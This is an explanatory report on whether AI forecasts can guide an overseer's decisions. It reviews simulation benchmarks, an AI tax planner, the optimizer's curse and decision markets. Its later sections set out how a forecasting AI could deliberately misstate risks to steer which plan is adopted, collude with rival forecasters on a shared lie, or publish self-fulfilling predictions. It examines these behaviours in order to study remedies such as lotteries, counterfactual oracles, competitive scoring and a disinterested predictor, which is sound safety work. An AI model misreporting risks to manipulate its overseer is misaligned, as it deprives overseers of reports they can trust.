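Micropolis is the open-source version of the 1989 game SimCity. Lee and colleagues let 15 of its cities run without a mayor and asked models to forecast population, pollution and disasters such as plane crashes, up to ten game years ahead. On 940 questions, the true chance was above zero but no more than 5%, averaging 1.5%. Every model overestimated these chances, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%. More capable models tended to overestimate less.

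Some of this overestimation is unavoidable. Suppose half of all cities have a 1% chance of a disaster and half have a 19% chance, and the report doesn't show which are which. The best forecast is 10% for every city. If an experimenter looks only at the cities with a 1% chance, that forecast will be nine points too high. Lee and colleagues selected the rare events by their true probability, so even a sensible forecaster with incomplete information would overestimate them on average. The base rate did not beat most of the models on these questions.

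The size of the error also depended on how many questions each prompt contained. In a further test with eight models, the average overestimate was about 15 percentage points with one question per prompt and about 7 with 50. When asked one question at a time, GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 65% to almost a quarter of the questions, and 65% was one of the example answers in the prompt. An overseer who asks only for a single forecast about one possible disaster is using the format that did worst in this test. It would be sensible to ask about the disaster several times, among other questions, and check whether the answer changes.

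### New facts in a strategy game

FreeCiv is an open-source game similar to *Civilization*. Lee and colleagues had the computer play eight games with five civilizations each, saved each game at turn 60, and replayed it 1,000 times from there to turn 210. A typical question is whether two civilizations will be at war on turn 150.

In the test of conditional forecasts, a model first answered such a question without extra help. It then received one fact about turns 61 to 90, for example that a civilization had lost at least three cities, and answered again. The true conditional probability is the event's frequency among the replays in which the fact held.

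When the fact changed the true probability by more than five points, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. They were much worse at getting the size of the change right. Across all the questions, forecasts moved by about 18 points on average, while the true probability moved by about 7. Only 7 of the 24 models scored better with the fact than without it. Scores fell most when the fact concerned the same quantity as the question, such as a loss of cities when the question was about the number of cities.

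But most of the error was present before the models received the new fact. Their forecasts were typically about 34 points from the truth after the update, and their base rates, which ignore the fact, were typically about 25 points off. A forecaster who gave the true base rate and ignored the fact would have been only about 12 points off. An overseer should therefore check the AI's base rate before checking how it adjusts for the new fact.

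These forecasts are conditional rather than interventional. A civilization that loses three cities has often been at war, and the war itself may cause it to lose more territory later.

Lee and colleagues tested true interventions in the same game in a June 2026 pilot. They edited a saved game, either to turn one civilization into a republic or to give it 500 gold, and asked nine models what would follow. They report a small average gain for every model on both interventions. They also gave one model, Claude Opus 4.5, a conditional wording that changed nothing in the game. Its Brier score was 0.165 with the wording and 0.169 without it, but rose to 0.360 with the real switch to a republic. This suggests the model reacted to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if", although a higher Brier score means its forecasts were less accurate.

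The pilot scored each forecast against a single continuation of the game, so luck affected every score. Lee and colleagues call its interventions demonstrations. The November version removed most of the luck, but it tests conditional forecasts in the strategy game and interventional forecasts in the simulated epidemic. Neither version shows whether a model would confuse the two kinds of forecast when asked about the same event.

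Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on real-world conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The systems seemed not to have fully grasped what a conditional question was. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump once a model understands the concept, and they hope to have a better measurement within a few months.

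### Vaccination in an epidemic

The epidemic simulator, Starsim, is the closest of the three to the port problem, because the forecaster has to predict the effects of someone's action. Each simulated region has 5,000 people. On day 21, a vaccination campaign reaches 25%, 50% or 90% of them and cuts each vaccinated person's risk of infection per exposure by 95%. The models forecast how many people will catch the disease after day 20.

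Four regions differ in how easily the disease spreads. The next table gives the median result of 1,000 replays for the region where it spreads most slowly. In that region, 431 people had caught the disease by day 20.

| Share vaccinated | New infections by day 40 | New infections by day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,669 | 2,824 |
| 25% | 863 | 1,383 |
| 50% | 388 | 494 |
| 90% | 55 | 55 |

One of the 24 models left some vaccination questions unanswered. The other 23 all beat a forecast that ignored the campaign and used the number of infections in the other unvaccinated regions. That forecast is easy to beat, but 22 of the 23 also did better than they would have by repeating their own no-vaccination forecasts, so they made some use of the information about the campaign.

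For scenarios without vaccination, Lee and colleagues compared the models with a stronger baseline, a standard set of equations that uses only the numbers in the report. In the same region, 327 people are infectious on day 20 and 4,569 have never caught the disease. Each infectious person meets about six people a day and has a 3% chance of infecting each one who is still susceptible. The first day of the forecast therefore brings about 54 new infections (327 × 6 × 0.03 × 4,569/5,000). About a tenth of the infectious people recover that day, and the forecaster repeats the calculation for each day up to day 40 or 60.

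This method came within 12% of the true median on every question. Only 7 of the 24 models beat it, even though it gives a single number with no range, which the scoring penalises. Those seven include most of the strongest models, but the best score went to GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model. All seven did some separate reasoning before they answered, which eight of the 24 models did not. So the poor results may be due more to how little the models calculated than to what they understood. An AI that can run a program would presumably run the equations.

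Lee and colleagues do not report how the equations would have done with vaccination included, so the 23-out-of-23 result is against a much weaker baseline. The scores also don't measure whether a model gets the campaign's effect right, which is what an overseer most wants to know. With half the region vaccinated, the campaign prevents about 1,280 infections by day 40 (1,669 − 388). A model that forecasts 1,869 infections without the campaign and 588 with it is 200 too high both times but has the effect exactly right. A model that forecasts 1,469 and 588 would get a similar score, because it also misses by 200 each time, but it puts the effect at only 881.

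### From simulated worlds to real ones

A model could do well in these games because their public code was in its training data. Lee and colleagues suggest hiding some of the rules in future versions. The simulations are also much simpler than an economy. Outcomes depend on the full saved state of the world, but the models were given only a report, so some of their error was unavoidable.

Still, at least one fault seen in a game also appeared with real data. In the strategy game, models set the upper ends of their ranges too low. Outcomes should exceed a calibrated forecaster's 75th percentile at most a quarter of the time, but at 150 turns ahead they exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues then gave models historical figures on measles in American states between 1928 and 1962, and at 20 weeks ahead the outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time.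 A model can thus exaggerate the chance of a rare event and also underestimate how large something will grow. For the port, the model might give the overseer too high a probability of any serious job losses and too low a figure for the worst case.

The ranking of models in the simulations agrees closely with their ranking on FutureEval's leaderboard (a correlation of 0.90), but only weakly with their ranking on ForecastBench's (0.37, on 17 models). Much of the agreement is because generally capable models do better across tasks.

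Another way to test causal forecasts is to ask about real policies whose effects researchers have already measured. He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, gave four language models 40 such cases, each from a randomised trial or a similar method that separates cause from coincidence. The models were right 79.6% of the time overall, but that figure overstates their ability. Fourteen cases were yes-or-no questions, and the right answer to at least 13 of them was "no", so a model could have scored 93% on those by always answering "no". On the other 26, which asked whether the policy increased something, decreased it or made no difference, the models were right 69.3% of the time.

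In one case, daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness went up, apparently because parents treated the fine as a price. The models got this right only 39% of the time, although the study is famous and was probably in their training data. They were also easily misled. They got the direction right 72% of the time when asked a plain question, but only 34% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, when the prompt mentioned an invented consensus of analysts that the policy had done nothing. The best model, GPT-5.2, got the direction right in 94% of trials across all the prompts, so this weakness varies a great deal between models. No published study of a new action like the port move could be in the training data, so accuracy could be lower.

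### Building a causal forecast from conditional ones

Alexander reports a remedy, which is to compare only cases that match on other variables. It works in the earlier example of 200 port regions, where unemployment rose in 21% of the regions that a big shipper left and 9% of the others, even though the departures had no effect on unemployment.

To correct this, the AI makes separate forecasts for declining regions (25%) and stable ones (5%), and then averages them using the same half-and-half mix for both choices:

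- If the shipper leaves: 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 5% = 15%.
- If the shipper stays: 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 5% = 15%.

The apparent effect disappears, as it should.

The method fails if the AI leaves out a cause. Suppose some declining regions have a large factory that is about to close, and shippers hear about closures before statisticians do. Unemployment rises in 45% of the declining regions with such a factory and 5% of those without one. Among the declining regions that shippers left, 60% have such a factory, compared with 10% of those where they stayed. An AI that doesn't account for the factories will find that unemployment rises in 29% of the declining regions after a departure and 9% where the shipper stayed. After averaging with the stable regions, it will report that a departure raises the chance of an increase in unemployment from 7% to 17%, when departures actually have no effect.

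Adding every available variable is also risky. If the AI compares only regions with the same number of dock jobs a year later, it will miss any damage the departure did by cutting dock jobs. Somebody therefore has to decide which variables are causes and which are consequences. Ten yes-or-no variables also produce 1,024 combinations, so 200 regions would leave most combinations with no cases, and the AI would have to fill those in by judgment.

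A strategy game is a good place to test whether causal forecasts can be built from conditional ones. An experimenter could build a causal forecast this way, then reload the game, make the change, and check whether the forecast was right. Alexander says the Forecasting Research Institute is using FreeCiv to study how well AI systems distinguish the different kinds of forecast. If the method fails in a game where the experimenter can list every variable, it is unlikely to work for a real port.

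### A simulated economy used for planning

The questions in ForecastBench-Sim are about the simulated world, so the replays settle the answers. A simulator of a real economy, by contrast, produces only another forecast. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes such a simulator, built for AI planners and based on American data.

In their simulation, a neural network trained on interviews with real households between 2014 and 2018 predicts how each simulated household will change its spending and working hours when its circumstances change. The rest of the economy follows textbook equations. A single firm, for example, produces output *Y* = *ZK*<sup>*α*</sup>*L*<sup>1−*α*</sup>, where *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *Z* is productivity and *α* sets capital's weight relative to labour. Each year the households' choices determine total labour and consumption, the equations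 give production, wages and debt, and the households respond the next year. To set unknown quantities such as *α*, Mi and colleagues tried 512 combinations of values and kept the one that best reproduced the years 2015 to 2019.

The model's one-year forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8% of the actual levels of output, consumption and capital. This is less impressive than it sounds because output rarely changes by more than a few percent in a year. In a harder test, the model ran from 2014 onwards without corrections. Over 2020–2024, it tracked the level of output better than an economic model that Mark Gertler published in 1999. But its typical error for annual output growth was 2.71 percentage points, slightly larger than the older model's 2.66.

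Neither model predicted the contraction of 2020. When Mi and colleagues added to their model's inputs that people had worked 8% fewer hours than planned that year, it predicted that output would fall by 3.3% and rebound by 5.2% in 2021. The actual rebound was 6.1%. The model was therefore better at predicting the effects of a shock than the shock itself, which would still be useful to an overseer asking about the effects of a known action.

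Nobody can check most of those effects. Mi and colleagues used both models to estimate what would have happened if the government had borrowed much more after 2014. In both, consumption rose at first and investment fell, but output rose by 0.1% in the new model and fell by 0.5% in Gertler's. They acknowledge that the comparison can't establish which model is correct, because the extra borrowing never happened.

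They then had a language model, a version of DeepSeek Flash, set tax policy in the simulated economy. In one arm it chose taxes directly. In the other it proposed several policies, ran each through the economic model and picked one. GDP was 10.29% higher by 2025 with the second approach when the simulation included an epidemic in 2020, and 8.89% higher when it didn't.

Both figures are simulated GDP in the same model that the AI used to choose its policies. They show that the AI can use a planning tool, but not that American output would rise by a tenth. Most of the gain comes from people working longer hours after the AI cut income taxes and made them less progressive. Hours rose by 15% with the epidemic and 13% without. But the simulated households are least accurate on changes in working hours, with an error score of 0.94, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the score for predicting the average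 change for everyone. The simulation also has too few people who don't work. And the households' behavior is based on the taxes of 2014–2018, so Lucas's warning applies to any large departure from those.

When Mi and colleagues told the planner to maximise a measure of social welfare instead of GDP in the simulation, it raised taxes, and GDP ended up 11% lower than when the AI chose directly. An overseer who had heard only about the gain in welfare would not have known about this side effect.

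### The optimizer's curse

Even if a model is right on average, its estimate for the best-looking plan is likely to be too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose every available tax plan would raise GDP by 1%, and a model estimates each plan's effect with a random error that has a standard deviation of two percentage points. If an AI runs the plans through the model and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will probably be above the true 1%.

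| Plans compared | Average estimate for the chosen plan | Its true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 6.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 7.5% | 1% |

The estimates still average 1% across all the plans. But the top plan ranks first because the model's error happened to be in its favour, and the more plans the AI tries, the larger that error will be.

Searching can still be worthwhile. If the true gains also vary between plans, with a standard deviation of one point around an average of 1%, the best-looking of 100 plans will raise GDP by about 2.1% on average, twice as much as a plan picked at random, though the model's estimate will be about 6.6%. An overseer who knew the standard deviations of both the true gains and the model's errors could correct the estimate by keeping only a fifth of its excess over the average (1% + (6.6% − 1%)/5 ≈ 2.1%). In practice, the overseer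 doesn't know how large the model's errors are.

Mi and colleagues' search for the best settings is an example of the curse. They scored each of the 512 combinations by its error on three simulated runs, and the best combination had an error of 1.03. On five new runs over the same years, its error was 1.31, or 28% higher. The new runs were slightly harder, but the error of the settings they had started with rose by only 5%. For 2020–2025, the best combination's error was 3.70, though the pandemic explains much of that.

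The new runs can show that a result depended on lucky random numbers, but they can't reveal a fault in the model. If the simulated households respond too strongly to tax cuts, they will do so in every run, and an AI that searches for high GDP will tend to choose tax cuts. The 10.29% may well include some error of this kind. A better check is to score the chosen plan with a second model that wasn't used to choose it. In the first example, a second model with independent errors would estimate the winner's gain at 1% on average, however many plans the AI had tried. But two models built on the same data and textbook equations would share many of their errors, so the second would confirm some of the first one's mistakes.

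The same thing can happen to a forecast of harm when nobody is being dishonest. Suppose the chain's AI considers 100 ways of rearranging its freight, each with a true 12% risk of seriously raising unemployment. Its estimates of that risk are right on average but have a standard deviation of three percentage points. If it proposes the plan with the lowest estimate and doesn't correct for having picked the lowest of 100, it will report a risk of about 4.5% on average. An overseer who sees only that plan can't tell that the estimate is too low, so they should ask how many plans the AI considered and what risk it estimated for each.

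## Decision markets and the incentive to misreport

An AI that proposes the safest-looking of 100 plans can understate a risk by accident. It may also have a reason to misstate risks deliberately, even if it cares only about its score, because its forecasts determine which plan the overseer adopts and therefore which forecast is scored.

Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. In an ordinary prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and its price is an estimate of the event's probability. A decision market runs one such market for each option. The organiser adopts the option with the best price, then voids and refunds the bets on the others. Hanson later called government by such markets "futarchy". Hanson's *Conditional Markets* lists unemployment among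 the outcomes that traders could price.

For the port, traders in one market would bet on whether unemployment will rise if the chain moves its imports, and traders in another would bet on whether it will rise if the chain stays.

### Talking down a good plan

Suppose plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B has a 10% chance. The overseer adopts whichever plan the AI rates higher and scores only the forecast for that plan, using the Brier score. If the AI is honest, the overseer adopts A, and the AI's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the AI gives A a 5% chance and is honest about B, the overseer adopts B, and the AI's expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Nobody carries out plan A, so the overseer doesn't discover that the 5% was wrong.

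The AI does better under B because B's failure is easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) traces this problem to the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. In 2010 they proved that if the overseer always adopts the best-looking plan, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that a single forecaster will reveal which plan is best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the overseer doesn't have to say which outcomes are good.

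This incentive can favour caution. If the risk of serious job losses is 12% with the move and 4% without it, the AI has a smaller expected loss when the chain stays, and the overseer would also want the chain to stay. But in a region where the risk is 40% if the chain stays and 95% if it moves, the AI's expected loss is 0.24 if the chain stays and about 0.05 if it moves, so the AI would do best by exaggerating the danger of staying.

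Traders in a market have a slightly different incentive, because they earn money by correcting a wrong price. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) imagine a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 67% chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last trader before the decision knows that solar's chance is 33%. If the trader only corrects solar's price, the company chooses wind, the solar bets are void, and the trader earns nothing. But if the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the trader profits from having corrected its price.

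A port market could fail in the same way. A trader who discovers that the fishermen's cold store will close might know that the move is riskier than its price suggests. If warning the chain persuades it to stay, the trader earns nothing. To profit, the trader has to make staying look even worse, so that the chain moves and the damage happens.

### Choosing by lottery

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives a fix for the incentive to misreport in markets. To apply it, the overseer picks the plan by a lottery that gives every plan some chance, then divides the forecaster's score by the probability the lottery gave the adopted plan.

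Suppose the overseer gives the better-looking plan a 99% chance and the other a 1% chance. An honest AI then expects a loss of

0.99 × (0.24/0.99) + 0.01 × (0.09/0.01) = 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33.

The chances cancel out, so the AI's expected loss is the sum of its losses on both plans, regardless of which plan it makes look better. If it gives A a 5% chance, its expected loss on A rises from 0.24 to about 0.54 and the total rises to about 0.63, so it can no longer gain by steering the overseer towards B.

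Chen and colleagues prove that the lottery must give every plan some chance of adoption. If a plan had no chance, its outcome would never affect anyone's score, and two forecasters who disagreed only about that plan would expect the same score from any given report. No scoring rule could then give each of them a reason to report their own belief.

The repair is expensive because the score of a plan with a 1% chance of being chosen is multiplied by 100. A market organiser who could normally lose at most $10,000 on that plan could then lose $1 million, and the possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. If the organiser has only $200,000, every option must have at least a 5% chance (10,000/200,000). With ten such options, the best one can have at most a 55% chance, and with more than 20, the organiser cannot afford any lottery.

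The overseer must also sometimes carry out a plan that everyone believes is harmful. If a plan has a 50% chance of ruining a port region, giving it a 1% chance of adoption adds half a percentage point to the risk of ruin. That may be tolerable once, but an overseer who makes 200 such decisions would ruin one region on average.

Chen and colleagues concede that a manager who promises to sometimes hire the slower of two developers is "simply not credible". After seeing the forecasts, the manager would rather hire the faster one, and a forecaster who expects this again has an incentive to misreport. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices, and that training an AI on options with tiny probabilities takes enormous amounts of data.

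In their 2014 article, Chen and colleagues show that the overseer can avoid the lottery by asking one expert to recommend a plan and paying according to the result. This works for a broad class of preferences, but the overseer has to state in advance how much each outcome is worth. An AI paid for low unemployment around the old port would have no reason to mention the cold store if its closure eliminated few jobs.

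*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of a proxy for the outcome. The overseer can observe the proxy whichever plan they adopt. For the port, the proxy could be a survey asking local employers how many people they would lay off if the chain left. The AI would have a reason to forecast the survey results honestly, but the employers might be wrong about what they would do.

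### Prices that reflect why a plan was adopted

Even if every trader is honest, a price can mislead the overseer about what a plan will cause. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* and *Prediction Markets are Confounded* both argue that the market pays for accurate conditional forecasts (what happens if the plan is adopted), while the overseer needs interventional ones (what adopting the plan causes). Suppose a contract pays out if a person dies, but applies only if that person's vitamin D level is high. A trader who thinks vitamin D does nothing should still pay less for it than for the same contract without that condition, because people with high levels tend to be richer and thinner.

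In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson answers these critics and works through a coin game that one of them devised. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Traders bet on heads for each coin, and the organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price. A day before trading ends, they reveal which way coin B always lands.

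Early bets on B carry almost no risk. If B turns out to be the tails coin, its price collapses, the organisers flip A, and everyone who bet on B gets a refund. Traders should therefore pay nearly $1 for B, even though A is the better coin. When Bolton Bailey ran the game as an experiment, traders did push B's price far above A's.

In that game the price becomes correct before the decision, but a small change to the rules prevents this. Each day, trading now has a one-in-30 chance of ending at once, and the organisers have a one-in-30 chance of revealing coin B. In 200 games, trading would end before the reveal in about 100. If the organisers flip B in all of those, it lands heads 59 times. In the other 100, they flip B only in the 59 games where it is the heads coin. B therefore lands heads in 118 of 159 flips, so the correct price for a bet on it is 74 cents. At that price the organisers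 will choose an unrevealed B over A, even if A has a 70% chance of heads.

Hanson agrees that these prices mislead but thinks organisers can avoid the problem, which arises when new information appears after traders set a price but before somebody decides. He recommends announcing the time of the decision just before it is made and letting people with inside information trade. If the time is uncertain, organisers can hold a market before each possible decision and include "wait" as an option. The advice is sensible, but the insider in the port case is the chain's AI. If it trades, it might put its knowledge into the price, or it might profit by misleading the market as the solar trader did.

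A lottery also removes this fault. In the earlier example of 200 port regions, departures only seemed to raise unemployment, because shippers had mostly left declining regions. If a lottery decided which regions shippers left, about half of those regions would be declining, and unemployment would rise in about 15% of regions whether shippers left or stayed. Traders who knew this would set the same price for leaving and staying.

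The overseer could choose at random in only 1% of cases, follow the prices in the rest, and let bets count only in the random cases. But traders would then have little reason to spend weeks studying a port for a bet that is almost certain to be void.

### Trials of decision markets

Alexander writes that prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional questions, partly because refunds are awkward and partly because sports betting attracts more customers. Cryptocurrency organisations have run most of the trials so far, though one of the more careful ones comes from social science.

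In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 published experiments would give the same result if repeated. The traders knew that the researchers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Between 54% and 62% of the repeated studies gave the same result, depending on the measure. The trial shows that a decision market can run with some random choices. Moving the chain's imports would change the port, though, while choosing to repeat an experiment doesn't change whether its finding is true.

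Optimism, a group that runs linked blockchains, used a market in 2025 to choose five of 22 projects for grants. Traders used play money to forecast how much each project's deposits would grow over 84 days. Optimism's grants council separately chose five projects from the same list. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 people took part after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

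The market and the council chose two of the same projects. The market's other three picks attracted about $32.5 million more in deposits than the council's, mainly because of one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market also picked the worst performer among all the winners. A commenter who had taken part in the council's selection objected that the council had received little more than a list of names, and that a random selection would have been a better comparison.

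The forecasts were much too high. Traders expected deposits in the five winning projects to grow by about $239 million in total, but deposits grew by only about $31 million. Deposits in the project with the highest forecast, $59 million, stayed at zero. Optimism suggests that traders had no reason to avoid inflated forecasts because they were using play money, and that some may have traded strategically to influence the grants.

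The market also ranked projects by their expected growth, not by how much growth a grant would cause. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that the grants' apparent effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for how the projects were already growing. Someone could therefore have done well in this market by spotting projects that would grow anyway.

A July 2025 trial by the Uniswap Foundation came closer to estimating cause and effect. In it, 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000 on the deposits that four lending services would attract with and without a $100,000 grant (Geer, 2025, *Case Study*). The grant went to Morpho, which had the largest gap between the two forecasts. Its deposits then averaged $207 million over 30 days, 11.8% more than expected.

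That result can be used to check the forecast of Morpho's deposits with the grant, but nobody saw what the deposits would have been without it, so the gap that won Morpho the money can't be verified. The rule also let each service's supporters cheat by betting down the forecast of its deposits without the grant. If the service won, those bets would be void and the supporters would lose nothing. Geer doesn't report that anybody did this, but says insiders had more influence than expected. To get the port move approved, an AI could likewise exaggerate the harm of staying.

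Other organisations have tried related designs. Hajjar (2024), in *Futarchy, Today*, distinguishes markets that forecast a chosen measure, such as deposits, from those that forecast the price of an organisation's own token. MetaDAO uses the second kind. According to a pilot proposal to GnosisDAO, Kleros and Velora had already adopted experiments. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that in token-price markets, a proposal's submitter can raise its price without creating matching value. It concludes that human reviewers still have to screen proposals, so these markets would still need an overseer.

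### Self-fulfilling forecasts

An AI scored on its forecasts can also have a reason to influence events when nobody is choosing between plans. The theory of scoring rules mostly ignores this possibility. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* cites a 1956 paper in which McCarthy explicitly assumed that the forecaster cannot influence the predicted event.

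Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop that assumption. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability *p* of a bank run, and depositors react. The actual probability becomes

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling because each makes the last term zero. The table compares their expected Brier scores with those of two inaccurate forecasts.

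| Published chance of a run | Actual chance that follows | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% score equally well on average, so the AI has no incentive to choose 10%, which would probably save the bank. It scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which causes one almost 95% of the time. A logarithmic rule would penalize false certainty heavily enough to prevent this, but the best forecast would then be about 97%, which also makes a run very likely.

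The problem extends beyond this example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it is 0% or 100%. In their simulations, errors of more than five to ten percentage points were common. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model with audits.

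For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as they like, if they know the maximum influence a forecast can have on the outcome's probability. But if a change of one percentage point in the forecast can change the real probability by up to one point, and the overseer wants errors no larger than one point, their rule makes accuracy near 67% about 4,000 times as important as accuracy near 50%. An AI trained on it might make little effort to be accurate near 50%. If several forecasts are self-fulfilling, the AI will still prefer either the highest or the lowest of them. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the errors arbitrarily small.

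All of this assumes that the AI chooses its forecasts for the score they will earn once published, which some training methods avoid.

### Scoring only unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed scoring an AI only when nobody reads its answer. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that does nothing except answer questions. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

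1. The oracle writes down a forecast.
2. With a small probability, say 1%, the system hides the forecast from everyone. An automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.
3. The rest of the time, the operators shut the oracle down with a score of zero and only then read the forecast.

The oracle is scored only when its answer influences nobody, so its best answer is an honest forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it.

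Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody read the forecast, a company made its ordinary profit. If people read it, the company made 70% of its ordinary profit plus 60% of the forecast. For a company with an ordinary profit of 6, the network learned to forecast 6, but once people read that forecast, the profit was 7.8 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6). A self-fulfilling forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody read, but the forecasts that people read stayed too low.

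The overseer can accept that error when asking what would happen without any forecast. The port question is harder because the overseer wants to know what happens if the chain moves its imports. When the forecast is hidden, the chain has to decide without it, and the oracle predicts the result of that decision. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment works gets a useful answer only if doctors try the treatment when the answer is hidden. Similarly, the chain would sometimes have to move its imports without seeing a forecast that might have warned against it. This drawback is much like that of Chen and colleagues' lottery.

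The overseer also can't work around a hidden answer by asking a second oracle. The first oracle might predict this and forecast a world in which people act on the second oracle's answer, instead of a world without forecasts.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning, so nobody has to ignore a real warning. However, the forecast is presumably only as accurate as the AI's model of how people would behave without seeing it.

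### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two AIs for forecasts and score each on how much more accurate it is than the others. The scores always add up to zero, so an AI doesn't benefit from steering the overseer towards a predictable plan that its rivals can also forecast more accurately.

In the earlier example, plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B has a 10% chance. Two AIs know these probabilities, and both are honest about B. For each plan, the overseer believes whichever AI is more optimistic. If both AIs say that A has a 5% chance, the overseer adopts B, and each scores zero. This shared lie is unstable because if one AI told the truth about A, the overseer would adopt A, and the honest AI would expect to beat its rival by about 0.30 (0.54 − 0.24). Exaggerating B's chances doesn't help either. If an AI gave B a 90% chance, the overseer would adopt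 B, and that AI would expect to lose by 0.64.

Hudson proves that whenever no AI can gain by changing its own report, all of them report honestly on the best plan and the overseer adopts it without needing a lottery. The overseer can search many plans quickly by repeatedly asking which half contains the best plan, so 1,024 plans take ten comparisons. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule gives this guarantee, which suggests that ordinary training is unlikely to produce the right incentive by accident.

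The guarantee is weaker for plans the overseer rejects, because small lies about them can go unpunished. An overseer who also wants accurate forecasts for those plans can add a lottery, but it needs to include only the plans they would be willing to carry out.

In a small simulation with eight possible actions, Hudson trained neural networks to predict the outcome of each action, and a simulated user chose an action based on the predictions. With ordinary scoring, the networks became very accurate about the action the user chose, but their accuracy across all the actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the user's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy across all the actions and the user's results both kept improving. Competitive scoring also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned to manipulate.

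The proofs assume that all the AIs know the same true probabilities, which matters a lot for the port. Suppose the risk of a rise in unemployment is 12%, and the overseer approves any move with a forecast below 10%. One AI knows about the cold store and forecasts 12%, while the other has missed it and forecasts 3%. An overseer who believes the more optimistic AI will approve the move, even though the better-informed AI wins the contest. Hudson also proves a version of the result for an overseer who averages two forecasts, but the average here is 7.5%, so that overseer would approve the move too.

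In one version of the training, Hudson's simulation created some disagreement between two forecasts by randomly switching off parts of a network. Competitive scoring still worked, but two versions of one network probably share most of their blind spots. Hudson leaves relaxing the assumption of shared information to future work.

The AIs must also care only about their scores. If one of them wants the chain to move, it can report a risk of 4% when it knows the risk is 12%. Its rival may answer truthfully, but the overseer believes the lower figure and approves the move. The lie lowers the first AI's expected score by only 0.0064 points.

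## A predictor trained to have no stake in the outcome

An AI that wants the grocery chain's move approved can understate the risk and lose very little of its score. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) therefore propose getting the forecast from a separate AI that has no preference about what happens. In their design, called Scientist AI, the chain's AI could still plan the freight. Before each important action, the separate predictor would estimate the harm, and ordinary program code would block the action if the estimate was too high. Their paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, sets out requirements for such a predictor and proves theorems about it, but does not present a working one.

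Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an AI's behaviour alone does not reveal what it believes about harm, so an overseer cannot replace a second AI by watching how the first one acts. In one example, a medical AI knows exactly how two treatments affect its usual patients. Two different internal models fit everything it does, but they favour opposite treatments for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Similarly, thousands of routine freight contracts may not reveal what the chain's AI expects to happen when a big customer leaves a port for good.

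### From recorded claims to a guardrail

Ordinary language models learn to imitate human text, and developers then reward them for answers people like. Bengio and colleagues think both steps can give a model unintended goals, because it may copy human drives such as self-preservation or learn to influence whoever rates its answers.

Their first change is to the training data. A program marks each record either as an observation, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or as somebody's claim, with its source and date. *AI Safety* (2026), which places the design among other safety measures, gives the example of a company that states its product is safe. The predictor learns that the company made the statement, not whether it is true. Developers would train the predictor from scratch, because existing language models learned from text without these marks.

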